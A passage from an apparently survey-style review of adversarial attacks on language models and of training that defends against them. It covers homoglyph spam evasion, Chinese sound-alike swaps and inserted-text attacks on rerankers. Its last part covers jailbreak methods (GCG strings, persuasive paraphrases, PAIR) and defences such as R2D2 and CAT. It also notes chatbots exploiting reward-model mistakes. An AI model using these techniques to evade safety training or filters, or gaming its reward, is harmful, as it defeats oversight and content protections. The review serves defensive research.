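FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit on how far the vectors can move and takes more steps to find the most damaging shift. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this limit with ordinary projected gradient training on AG News. Raising the maximum shift from 0.01 to 0.1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8%, little better than with normal training, to 43.6%. They suggest that training with tiny shifts covers too little of the space around a text to prepare the model for a strong attack. Taking too many steps reduced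 both robustness and clean accuracy, possibly because the shifted vectors no longer resembled the original text.

Longer shifts didn't help against BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB++ was slightly less accurate than FreeLB. RanMASK, which hides random words and averages the model's outputs, did better than both, with 49.5% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on unattacked text was only 91.7%.

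The benchmark also shows how much some defences depend on knowing the attacker's synonyms. Li and colleagues normally gave the attackers a list from the counter-fitted embedding and the defenders a different one from GloVe. They then repeated the test on AG News with the same list for both sides:

| Defence | Accuracy under TextFooler, different lists | Accuracy under TextFooler, same list |
|---|---|---|
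| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

DNE, like ASCC, trains within the region between a word's synonyms. All three defences lost more than half of their gain over the 19.1% for normal training when the attacker used a different synonym list. The two lists overlapped considerably, so a list with less in common could have reduced the gain further.

### When a low success rate is misleading

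An attack can fail because the model is robust to it or because the defence hides information that the attack's search needs. The benchmark includes an example of the second case. SAFER classifies randomly altered copies of a text and can combine the results either by averaging the model's scores or by counting each copy's predicted label as a vote. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting, although clean accuracy was 94.3% with both.

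Voting hides small drops in confidence from the attacker. Suppose all 100 copies of a news report get the label "sport" with 95% confidence, and a synonym lowers this to 70%. An attacker who sees the average score drop keeps the synonym. With voting, all 100 copies still vote for "sport", so the attacker sees no change and discards it. TextFooler searches for a series of swaps that gradually lowers the score, and it can't find one if the score stays at 100% until several swaps have accumulated.

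RanMASK shows the same effect even more clearly. When it hid only 5% of the words, its accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6% with voting but 21.5% with averaging, barely above the undefended model's 19.1%. Li and colleagues recommend testing new defences with averaging, since existing attacks don't work well against voting.

These results may also help explain the conflicting figures for SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB. The benchmark figure is 39.5% with averaging. Bouri and Saoud list 9.5%, which could be a misprint for 39.5%, since many of their figures for other defences match the benchmark's. Bao and colleagues report 88.1%, a much higher figure that voting could explain.

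A single model can hide the same information if its confidence is extreme. With two possible labels, the model's confidence depends on the difference d between their raw scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If a swap lowers d from 3 to 2, confidence falls from 95.3% to 88.1%, and the attack keeps the swap. Multiplying all of the model's raw scores by 20 doesn't change the label of any text, but the same swap then lowers d from 60 to 40. Both confidences are so close to 100% that a computer normally stores each as exactly 1, so the attack detects no drop in confidence.

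Training that makes a model extremely confident could therefore lower the attack success rate without making the model harder to fool. A tester with access to the model's raw scores can check for this by dividing them by a constant before running the attack. The tester can also make adversarial examples against an ordinary model and try them on the defended one. If they fool the defended model after a direct attack on it has failed, the direct attack's search probably lacked information.

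### Transfer within and between families

A perturbation family is a group of attacks that make the same kind of change, such as character edits. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether protection against attacks on spam filters transfers within and between these families.

They trained one BERT model on examples from two attacks, one that inserts letters and another that inserts invisible characters. They kept seven other attacks out of the training. A second model trained on all nine served as the standard for comparison. In the table, accuracy is the share of altered spam messages that the filter caught:

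| Unseen attack | BERT without adversarial training | BERT trained on all nine attacks | Shortfall of BERT trained on two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted spaces | 94.1% | 98.7% | 2.3 points |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.7% | 0.2 points |
| Visible look-alikes, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.2% | none |
| Similar words | 97.2% | 98.9% | none |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.5% | 0.3 points |
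| Reordering characters | 86.5% | 98.2% | 4.0 points |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 99.5% | 19.8 points |

Salman and colleagues put the first five attacks in the same family as letter insertion, although one of them replaces whole words. Training on two attacks protected against this group almost as well as training on all nine. But the model trained on two attacks caught only 79.7% of messages altered with homoglyphs, such as a Cyrillic "a" in place of a Latin one, compared with 99.5% for the model trained on all nine. They conclude that training on an attack protects mainly against others in the same family.

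The starting accuracies make this conclusion less clear. BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the messages altered by the first five attacks, so those attacks are a weak test of transfer. Its accuracy on homoglyphs started much lower, and training on the other two attacks raised it by 38 points, about two thirds of the gain from training on all nine. For inserted spaces, training on the other attacks achieved only half of the possible gain. A lot of protection therefore carried over between attack families, but BERT still missed one in five homoglyph messages.

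This was also a replay test, because Salman and colleagues used altered versions of 300 spam messages that they had made in advance. A fresh attack on the retrained models could have succeeded more often.

The researchers tested whether the attacks would work on real phones by sending ten messages of each hidden type to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, but the reordering characters did not. The largest gap is therefore for an attack that spammers could use in practice, though a table of look-alike characters could undo many of the substitutions before the text reaches the classifier.

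Training on all nine attacks lowered clean accuracy only from 99.33% to 98.93%, but it raised the share of legitimate messages marked as spam from 0.30% to 0.82%. This increase matters more when spam is rare. If 5% of messages are spam, about 14% of the messages the adversarially trained filter flags are legitimate, compared with about 5% for the original filter.

### Why inserted text escapes

An attacker can insert new text instead of altering existing words. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares edits with inserted text in three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages that match a search query, rerankers put those passages in a better order, and reward models score a chatbot's answers.

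In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and a retriever ranked a passage about trees first after 40 word swaps chosen by gradient. The swaps turned half of the passage into nonsense, but it should still have ranked low because it didn't answer the question. Inserting the query into an advertisement for a thriller also made the advertisement rank first. The researchers counted an edit to an irrelevant passage as successful if the passage ranked first, and an attack on a reward model as successful if a rejected answer outscored the preferred one.

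Their training discourages such increases in score. For most of the attacks, the researchers altered each training text with a single change and added this penalty to the loss:

w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here s(x) is the original text's score, s(x′) is the altered text's score, and w sets the strength of the training. An edit that raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5 gets a penalty of 0.25w, while an edit that lowers the score gets none.

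The table shows attack success rates for the rerankers, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, the maximum allowed. Sentence insertion succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score at all.

| Training | Character and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
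| None | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Character and simple word edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Embedding shifts | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

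Training on one kind of edit made it harder to attack the reranker with other kinds. For example, training on character and simple word edits raised the average number of gradient-guided swaps an attack needed from 62 to 106. But training on any kind of edit gave little protection against an inserted sentence, and training on insertions made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits.

This is plausible because a model learns different things from the two kinds of training. To resist edits, it must keep its score from rising too much when a word changes. An inserted sentence can leave every original word in place, so to resist insertions the model must identify the new text as irrelevant.

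In reward models, training on one attack gave some protection against others. Training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of character and simple word edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, a larger improvement than training on embedding shifts achieved. Training models to give paraphrases similar scores had little effect on robustness in any of the three kinds of model.

Combined training, which used both embedding shifts and inserted text, protected the reward models better than training on a single attack did, even against that attack. After combined training, gradient-guided swaps succeeded on 64.7% of answers, compared with 68.3% after training on those swaps alone and 95.3% without adversarial training. Inserted sentences raised the score in 0.03% of cases, down from 2.33%. Masked-model swaps, which were not used in training, still succeeded 97.0% of the time but took 83 steps on average,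 up from 49.

The success rates are high partly because the attacks were allowed long searches. The search could test 256 altered versions at each of up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 in total. The researchers also tried a smaller search on retrievers, with 64 versions at each of up to 128 steps, or up to about 8,200 in total. Adversarial training appeared to reduce attack success much more against this smaller search. Tests that use only a short search can therefore overstate the protection from training, because training may only have made successful attacks take longer to find.

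The combined training slightly lowered the reward models' average accuracy across two collections of human preferences, from 63.3% to 62.9%. The retrievers and rerankers became slightly better at their ordinary tasks.

The researchers then trained chatbots using 8-billion-parameter reward models. This acts as another unseen attack, because a chatbot learns to write whatever scores well. With one setting, a language model acting as judge preferred the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39.9%, with the rest tied. The first chatbot also changed less from its original behaviour, which suggests that it exploited fewer mistakes in the scores.

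### What transfer depends on

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for detectors of machine-written text. It trains a detector and an attacker together in a system called GREATER. The attacker uses another model to estimate which words matter most, shifts their vectors and converts the results back into real words. It replaces words until the detector makes a mistake, then undoes any unnecessary replacements. The detector and attacker learn in the same training step, so the examples become harder as the detector improves.

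Ten ways of altering text and six adversarial attacks had an average success rate of 5.53% against GREATER, so its protection extended beyond the attacker used in training. But the rate against the best earlier defence was only 0.67 percentage points higher, so training the attacker and defender together may have contributed little of the total protection.

The task of detecting machine-written text may also have made transfer easier. Replacing a few words in a machine-written text leaves it machine-written, whereas a word swap can turn a positive review into a negative one. GREATER can therefore train on strong attacks with less risk of teaching the detector wrong labels. When an attack fails, GREATER uses the most heavily altered text, whereas A2T discards failures.

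For sentiment and entailment, training on a strict attack such as A2T leaves out many of the changes that a freer attack can make, but training on a freer attack produces more wrong labels and can reduce clean accuracy, as TextFooler did for the LSTM. Embedding-space training avoids some of this tradeoff because it doesn't need a list of substitutes, and FreeLB++ did best once its shifts were large enough.

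Transfer also depends on how an attack changes the model's input. Typos and synonym swaps had a similar effect on the word-level LSTM, and training on one helped against the other. Homoglyphs produce tokens in BERT that inserted Latin letters don't, and an inserted sentence adds tokens without changing the existing ones. A defender can use these differences to choose which attacks to train on, since a second synonym attack will often add less protection than one that inserts text.

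### Combining several models

No training set can include every attack, but a text that fools one model may not fool another, especially if the two split text into tokens differently. Salman and colleagues combined their BERT model, which was trained on two attacks, with an LSTM and fastText, a small, fast text classifier. The combined filter marked a message as spam if any of the three models did, so spam had to fool all three to get through.

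This filter caught 88.6% of the homoglyph messages, compared with 79.7% for the BERT model alone. These messages were again made in advance. An attacker who could query the whole filter could search for a message that fools all three models at once.

Marking a message as spam on just one model's vote also increases false alarms. The filter marked 2.94% of legitimate messages as spam, so if 5% of messages were spam, more than a third of the messages it flagged would be legitimate. An ensemble of seven ordinary models flagged 11.36% of legitimate messages, four times as many as an ensemble of three, but caught only 1.6 percentage points more of the homoglyph spam.

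For banking alerts and one-time passwords, Salman and colleagues recommend blocking a message only if a majority of the models or all of them agree, because blocking a legitimate message can lock someone out of an account. With the three-model filter that includes the adversarially trained BERT, a majority vote caught 48.6% of the homoglyph messages, and requiring all three models to agree caught 20.6%.

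## Does the robustness carry over to other languages?

Nearly all the results so far come from English text. A company that moderates comments in Bangla or Chinese needs to know whether these attacks work in those languages and whether adversarial training helps against them. If training on English adversarial examples also made a multilingual model more robust in its other languages, the company would not have to build an attack for each one.

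### Rebuilding an attack for another language

An attack such as TextFooler relies on English tools at almost every step. Liu and colleagues replaced the English parts for Chinese, and Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, did so for Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers:

| Part of the attack | English | Chinese | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the words | Spaces | Jieba, a program that splits Chinese text into words | Spaces |
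| Substitutes | WordNet, counter-fitted embedding or BERT | HowNet or XLM-RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa, or a rewrite of the whole sentence |
| Sentence similarity | Universal Sentence Encoder | Multilingual version of the same encoder, minimum 0.9 | LaBSE, another multilingual encoder, minimum 0.7 |

XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) is a masked language model pretrained on text in 100 languages. Liu and colleagues preferred it to the usual Chinese models because those models predict one character at a time, and many Chinese words have two or more characters.

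Multilingual tools are less reliable for low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few tools of their own. Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, needed substitute words in 13 such languages, but some, such as Aragonese, had no WordNet and others had only a small one. They therefore replaced each word with the one whose vector in a multilingual model was closest. A Persian speaker who checked the results found that many of these "similar" words only rhymed or shared letters, such as *mârk* ("brand") and *mârd* ("evil"). An attack that relied on such vectors could often succeed just by changing the text's meaning.

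Rich morphology is another problem. When a verb has dozens of forms, a synonym dictionary supplies only the basic one, and the attack has to inflect it to fit the sentence. Word vectors may not help much, since Chiang and Lee found that even in English, a word's closest neighbours are often other forms of the same word. Two of the three Bangla attacks in *destroR* avoid this problem by rewriting the whole sentence, one with a paraphrasing model and the other by translating it into English and back.

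### Chinese characters that sound or look alike

People often type Chinese by entering a word's pronunciation in Latin letters, known as pinyin, and choosing from the characters with that sound. A typical typo is therefore a real character that sounds right but has the wrong meaning. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) points out that typing can't produce a character with a wrong stroke, so attacks on Chinese characters usually substitute a similar-sounding character or split a character into its parts.

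In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a shopping review begins 不好, "not good". The attack replaced 不 (*bù*, "not") with 部 (*bù*, "department"), and a character in the word for "pungent" with a similar-sounding one. BERT's prediction changed from negative with 99% confidence to positive with 89% confidence. A Chinese reader can recover the original by sounding it out, but the attack removed the clearest sign of a complaint from the text the model receives. Liu and colleagues observe that replacing 不 with a sound-alike or look-alike often turns a negative prediction positive.

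They also swapped characters that look alike. Replacing 没 ("have not") with 投 ("throw"), which shares its right-hand side, changed a review from positive to negative.

The table shows their results for BERT on shopping reviews. Four volunteers rated 30 examples of each attack from 1 to 5 on how well the original label still fitted and how fluent the text was. The last column gives the attack success rate after adversarial training.

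| Attack | Attack success | Words changed | Label still fits | Fluency | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet substitutes | 56.5% | 28.0% | 2.94 | 2.69 | 43.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa's guesses | 48.0% | 28.7% | 3.41 | 3.70 | 38.9% |
| Sound-alikes | 49.6% | 38.2% | 4.44 | 4.31 | 35.9% |
| Look-alikes | 31.0% | 36.6% | 3.75 | 3.31 | 15.7% |
| All four combined | 87.5% | 31.7% | 3.13 | 2.94 | 60.3% |

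Sound-alike substitutions preserved the label best, even though they changed the most words and don't preserve a character's meaning or appearance. HowNet substitutions, an approach adapted from English attacks, had the lowest ratings. Liu and colleagues explain that the model is robust to common synonyms, so the substitutions that succeed are mostly distant synonyms that don't fit the context. Sound-alike substitutions can also fail because some characters have several pronunciations, and the attack may match the wrong one.

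In Chinese, attackers can also write a character's pinyin instead of the character, which *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (2024) describes as a common way to get past word filters. Some published attacks switch to traditional characters, according to *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024). That paper's own attack works on Tibetan script, syllable by syllable.

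### Other scripts and mixed languages

Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) collected real mistakes from corrections to Wikipedia articles for *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*. Typos and misspellings occurred in many languages, but other mistakes were specific to one. Chinese had sound-alike errors, and Japanese had errors from converting typed sounds into characters. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, writers sometimes split a joined character in two, as when स्कूल ("school") becomes सकउल. Training on English typos does not expose a model to that kind of error.

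The researchers then inserted these mistakes into test sentences and asked language experts whether the results were realistic. The experts accepted about 95% or more of the French, German, Spanish and Hindi sentences, but only 92.3% of the Japanese and 86.2% of the Chinese ones, so the researchers left both out of the tests.

Many people also switch languages within a sentence. *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) turns this into an attack that aligns a sentence with its translations and replaces some of its phrases with the matching foreign ones. The attack cut the average accuracy of a large version of XLM-R on XNLI, an entailment test in 15 languages, from 79.85% to 8.18%. It doesn't need synonyms, because a translated phrase should mean the same thing as the original. But the altered text keeps its label only for readers who know all the languages in it.

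Switching scripts can have a similar effect. One Bangla comment in *destroR* has the word "pagol" ("mad") in Latin letters. When the paraphrase put that word into Bangla script and added another word, the model stopped labelling the comment negative.

### Training in the same language

Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 Chinese training reviews and trained BERT further on the successful examples. All their attacks then succeeded less often, though the combined attack still succeeded 60.3% of the time. The paper's summary reports a drop in attack success of up to 49.32%, which is the relative drop for look-alikes, from 31.0% to 15.7%. The paper doesn't give clean accuracy after training, so it is unclear whether the training reduced it. All the attacks tested were of kinds that the combined attack uses, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to unseen kinds of attack.

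Some defences for Chinese text instead give the model information about the characters. *RoChBert* (2022) links 7,707 characters in a network with about 110,000 connections, each joining two characters that sound or look alike. The aim is to cover swaps missing from the training examples. Simply adding the pronunciation (pinyin) to the input may not be enough. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) tested language models on offensive Chinese text disguised with sound-alikes. Adding pinyin made every model less accurate, partly because the models were poor at reading it.

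Li and colleagues studied a different task, detecting machine-written text. They report that their detector, GREATER, had the best overall results among the defences they tested in German and Urdu.

The largest of these experiments is the Bangla one. Ahmed and colleagues trained five models to label text positive, negative or neutral, using four datasets of between 1,957 and 35,266 texts, mostly from social media. They retrained each model in three ways, adding paraphrases, back-translations or examples from all the attack families. They then ran five attacks on the retrained models, namely their own three, TextFooler and BAE. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the models and datasets:

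| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Word swap using XLM-RoBERTa | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training on all families works best and that training on one attack also protects against others. The table supports the first claim only weakly, because the gaps between the three kinds of training are less than five points. Each result also comes from a single run, so some gaps could be due to chance.

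It doesn't support the second claim, because it has no results for models without adversarial training. The only available comparison is a separate test of one undefended BanglaBERT model, on which the paraphrase attack succeeded about 13% of the time and back-translation 14% to 18%. After adversarial training, the average rates for BanglaBERT were higher, at 16.3% and 23.4%. The texts and training data were different, so the higher rates don't show that the training did harm, but they give no evidence that it helped against these two attacks. The paraphrase attack also succeeded slightly more often after training on paraphrases than after training on back-translations, although one would expect a model to resist an attack better after training on it.

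Ahmed and colleagues used LaBSE rather than human readers to check whether the altered Bangla texts kept their meaning. They say LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short texts, and they give an example of a paraphrase that fooled the model but changed the meaning. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers often disagreed with the original labels of English texts altered by BAE, so some of BAE's 51.7% success rate in Bangla may come from texts whose correct label changed.

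Robustness depended more on the choice of model than on the training. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, but on 58.6% against BanglaBERT and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, both made specifically for Bangla. MuRIL was also the most robust under TextFooler and the two sentence-level attacks. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary of word pieces makes it depend less on single tokens, but they didn't test this.

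The opposite happened in Polish. *PL-Guard* (2025) tested models that flag unsafe text and found that versions of HerBERT, which was trained only on Polish, were the most robust. They lost less performance on altered text than GPT-4o-mini, a much larger multilingual model. These two results don't support a general rule about whether single-language models are safer.

### Carrying robustness from one language to another

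A multilingual model uses mostly the same parameters for all its languages, so training in one could change how it handles the rest. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, tested this with models that translate several languages into English. They added noise only to the French training sentences, by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping either letters or words. They then tested the models on noisy sentences in every language.

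The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better. Each arrow compares a model trained on clean text with one trained on noisy French. The training and test noise are of the same kind. The scores for Arabic, Japanese and Chinese come from a separate set of models.

| Source language | Clean text, clean training | Character noise | Word noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9 | 24.2 → 37.9 | 27.1 → 34.8 |
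| German | 36.5 | 23.8 → 26.2 | 25.3 → 26.9 |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 27.7 → 31.2 | 29.4 → 32.3 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 25.8 → 29.1 | 27.0 → 29.2 |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 23.1 → 26.1 |
| Japanese | 16.8 | 14.8 → 15.6 | 11.3 → 13.9 |
| Chinese | 21.1 | 20.3 → 21.0 | 15.2 → 17.8 |

Scores improved in every language, and most in French. The training recovered 77% of what French had lost to character noise, compared with 19% to 25% for German, Spanish and Italian. Training on a mixture of both kinds of noise raised scores on mixed noise by 9% to 10% in those three languages and by 12% to 15% in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese.

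Pan and colleagues conclude that robustness to character noise carries over better between related languages, and robustness to word noise between distant ones. Their evidence is weak. Character noise lowered scores by only 2.0 points in Japanese and 0.8 in Chinese, so training had little loss to recover. In Arabic, each kind of noise lowered scores by about 9 points, and the gains from training were similar for both, at 2.5 and 3.0 points.

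The transfer depended on the languages sharing an encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. When Pan and colleagues gave each source language its own encoder, the benefit almost disappeared. The score for German under character noise, for example, went from 23.3 to 23.0. This suggests that a shared encoder learns to treat a noisy sentence much like its clean version, and does so across several languages. But the noise was random, so the experiment doesn't test robustness to attacks.

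### Attacks in a language the defence never trained on

Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, used misleading text instead of random noise, extending Jia and Liang's distracting sentences to questions and passages in seven languages. In one example, a German question about a Spanish passage asks for a programming language used to write macros. The added sentence, in English, contains "RCA Records", and the model gives that as its answer.

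The model was multilingual BERT, trained to answer questions using English examples only. To defend it, Rosenthal and colleagues added English distracting sentences to the training passages. These are the F1 scores for one kind of distracting sentence, averaged over all 49 combinations of question and passage language:

| Language of the added sentence | Normal training | English adversarial training |
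|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| English | 27.7 | 46.9 |
| Same as the passage | 36.3 | 44.0 |
| Same as the question | 15.7 | 44.5 |

Training on English distractions protected the model in the other languages too. When the distracting sentence was in the language of the question, the attack cut the normally trained model's score by 36 points, but cut the score of the model trained on distractions by less than 6. Only 7 of the 49 combinations have an English question, so most of this improvement must come from other languages.

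Translating the training data helped even more. A model trained on passages, questions and distracting sentences in all seven languages scored 57.9 on ordinary passages and 57.6 on passages with a distracting sentence added in the question's language. Without adversarial training, the same attack cut the model's score from 58.3 to about 20.

The same rules produced the adversarial sentences in training and in the test, so the model had already trained on this type of attack, though only in English. It may have learnt to ignore sentences that merely repeat the question's wording, which could help in any language. Synonym and character attacks change different words and tokens in each language, so protection against them may transfer less well.

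Cooper Stickland and colleagues used many languages in pretraining. They gave a multilingual model pairs of sentences from before and after a correction, and trained it to produce similar vectors for both. They then trained it on English examples alone to pick out details such as cities and dates in flight requests. On noisy requests in several languages, its F1 score rose by 18.4 points. Noise had lowered comparable models' scores by only 9 to 10 points, so much of the gain must be general improvement at the task rather than robustness.

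### When a transferred model only seems robust

Manafi and Krishnaswamy studied 13 pairs of languages, each with a high-resource language and a related or neighbouring low-resource one, such as Spanish and Asturian. For each pair, they trained one model on each language, without adversarial training, and compared the two on the low-resource language. The main task was to find the names of people, places and organisations.

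Replacing both names and the words around them lowered multilingual BERT's F1 score by an average of 16.7 points when it had been trained on the low-resource language, but by only 4.4 when it had been trained on the high-resource one. In Asturian, the model trained on Spanish overtook the one trained on Asturian, scoring 84.6 against 79.7.

A small drop can also mean that a model's score was already low. After training on Arabic, multilingual BERT scored 45.0 on Persian text, and the changes lowered this to 44.9. The model trained on Persian fell from 90.3 to 56.7 but still scored much higher. The test also differed between the two models, because it replaced only words that appeared in each model's training data. Arabic and Hindi have different scripts and share few words, so the changes had no effect on a model trained on Arabic and tested on Hindi. In a second task, choosing the right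 title for a section of a Wikipedia article, training on the other language gave no such advantage.

### Using robust training to improve transfer

Robust training might also help a model do ordinary tasks in languages for which it has no labelled examples. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, start from the fact that a multilingual model gives "cat" and the French "chat" similar but not identical vectors. If a classifier trained on English labels an English sentence correctly but gets its French translation wrong, then

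f(E + δ) ≠ f(E)

Here f is the classifier, E stands for the English sentence's vectors, and δ is the small shift from English to French. A mistake caused by this shift has the same form as an adversarial example, so a classifier that tolerates small shifts should make fewer such mistakes.

They tested three ways of training multilingual BERT to tolerate such shifts, using only English examples. Average accuracy is measured on ordinary text in all the test languages, including English. The PAWS-X task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

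| Training | PAWS-X, 7 languages | XNLI, 15 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.4% | 66.0% |
| Adversarial shifts of the vectors | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Random shifts of the vectors | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| Random synonym swaps | 85.4% | 67.6% |

Adversarial training added little, and in Thai it lowered accuracy on XNLI from 53.0% to 50.6%. Randomly swapping synonyms in the English training text worked better, raising accuracy on PAWS-X from 74.2% to 78.3% in Korean and from 75.3% to 79.3% in Japanese. Gains tended to be larger in languages that differ more from English. Huang and colleagues argue that differences between languages aren't designed to fool a model, so preparing for typical shifts is more useful than preparing for the worst possible one. They didn't attack any of these models, so the improvement in transfer between languages isn't evidence of robustness to attacks.

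Safety training for chat models is mostly in English, and it generally protects less well in low-resource languages. A defence built from English prompts in *AnchorRep* (2026) also held up in Spanish and Chinese, but both languages have plenty of training text.

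## Does adversarial training work for generative language models?

A program can easily check whether an attack on a classifier has worked, because each text has one correct label. This is harder for a generative model, because a request can have many good answers and many bad ones. Most research on attacking these models concerns refusals. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer anyway. Attack success rate here means the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets such an answer.

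The attacker also has more freedom. An altered film review has to keep its label, so attacks on classifiers limit how far the text can change. A jailbreak only has to produce the harmful answer, so the attacker can reword the request completely or add any amount of text. Three classes of attack recur in the research:

- Optimised strings are pieces of text, often meaningless to a reader, that a search finds and adds to the request. The best-known attack of this kind, GCG, uses gradients to choose tokens, much as HotFlip does.
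- Persuasive paraphrases restate the request using techniques that work on people. PAP is an attack of this kind.
- In repeated rewriting, a second language model revises the request after each failed attempt. PAIR and TAP work this way.

Similarity still matters for ordinary requests, because a model should treat a reworded or misspelt question like the original. However, one of the first adversarially trained chat models answered "Could you please tell me a story?" but not "Tell me a story".

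### Judging whether an attack worked

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* points out that a generative model has a practically unlimited number of undesirable outputs, so it is hard to define a successful attack. Most studies use another language model to judge the outputs, and these judges make mistakes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a grader based on GPT-4o. After checking some answers by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks the grader counted as successful had failed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking depended on the measure of success.

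A model can also refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a training method of the same name, sampled ten answers to each harmful request. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, hardly changed the average success rate of attacks, but it made it more likely that at least one of the ten answers was harmful. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

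### Training on optimised strings

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a chat model on GCG's strings. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y. R2D2 searches for a string that makes the current model more likely to give the harmful answer, then trains on the altered request x′ with this loss:

−log p(y | x′) − log(1 − p(ŷ | x′)) − log p(y_u | x_u)

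The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term uses an ordinary request x_u and its answer y_u. Mazeika and colleagues found that without this term, the model could learn to refuse everything.

The search takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that one string takes 2,570 passes through the model, even though R2D2 saves time by updating its strings only every few training steps. Training a model with 7 billion parameters took 16 hours on eight large graphics processors, at a cost of $192 according to *MixAT*.

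R2D2 stopped GCG but made the model much less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful training requests, which were mostly commands. In *MixAT*'s tests, the R2D2 model answered only 30% of these harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the polite version, and it also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. It had apparently learnt to refuse requests because of their style as well as their harmful content.

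Researchers had missed this because they left the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, out of common tests of knowledge, such as the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. They did use the template when testing safety. The model could therefore refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on MMLU.

### Shifting the embeddings

Instead of searching for strings, Xhonneux and colleagues shift the token embeddings, as FreeLB does for classifiers. Their method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, limits how far each token's embedding can move, and trains the model to refuse the shifted request. Making an adversarial example takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570, and training on one batch takes 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

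With v for the request's embeddings and δ for the shifts, the loss is:

−log p(y | v + δ) + log p(ŷ | v + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

CAT's middle term differs from R2D2's. Once the harmful answer's probability is down to 1%, R2D2's term is only 0.01, so lowering the probability further barely changes it. CAT's term falls from −4.6 at 1% to −9.2 at 0.01%, so training continues to lower the probability. Xhonneux and colleagues found that using R2D2's version in their method gave a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness. They added cut-offs to keep training from lowering either safety term too far.

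A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the new model's probabilities with those of the original model, p₀:

(log [p(y | v + δ) / p₀(y | v)] − log [p(ŷ | v + δ) / p₀(ŷ | v)] − 1/(2β))²

This loss is smallest when the refusal has gained on the harmful answer by exactly 1/(2β), so training has a target to stop at. With β = 0.25, the target is 2. Lowering β raises the target, which made models more robust but less useful.

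After CAPO training, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attack by GCG, PAIR and a third method on 40 harmful requests. The same training without embedding shifts made another model no more robust, so the protection came from the shifts. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding shifts and under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only about four models.

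### What the protection costs

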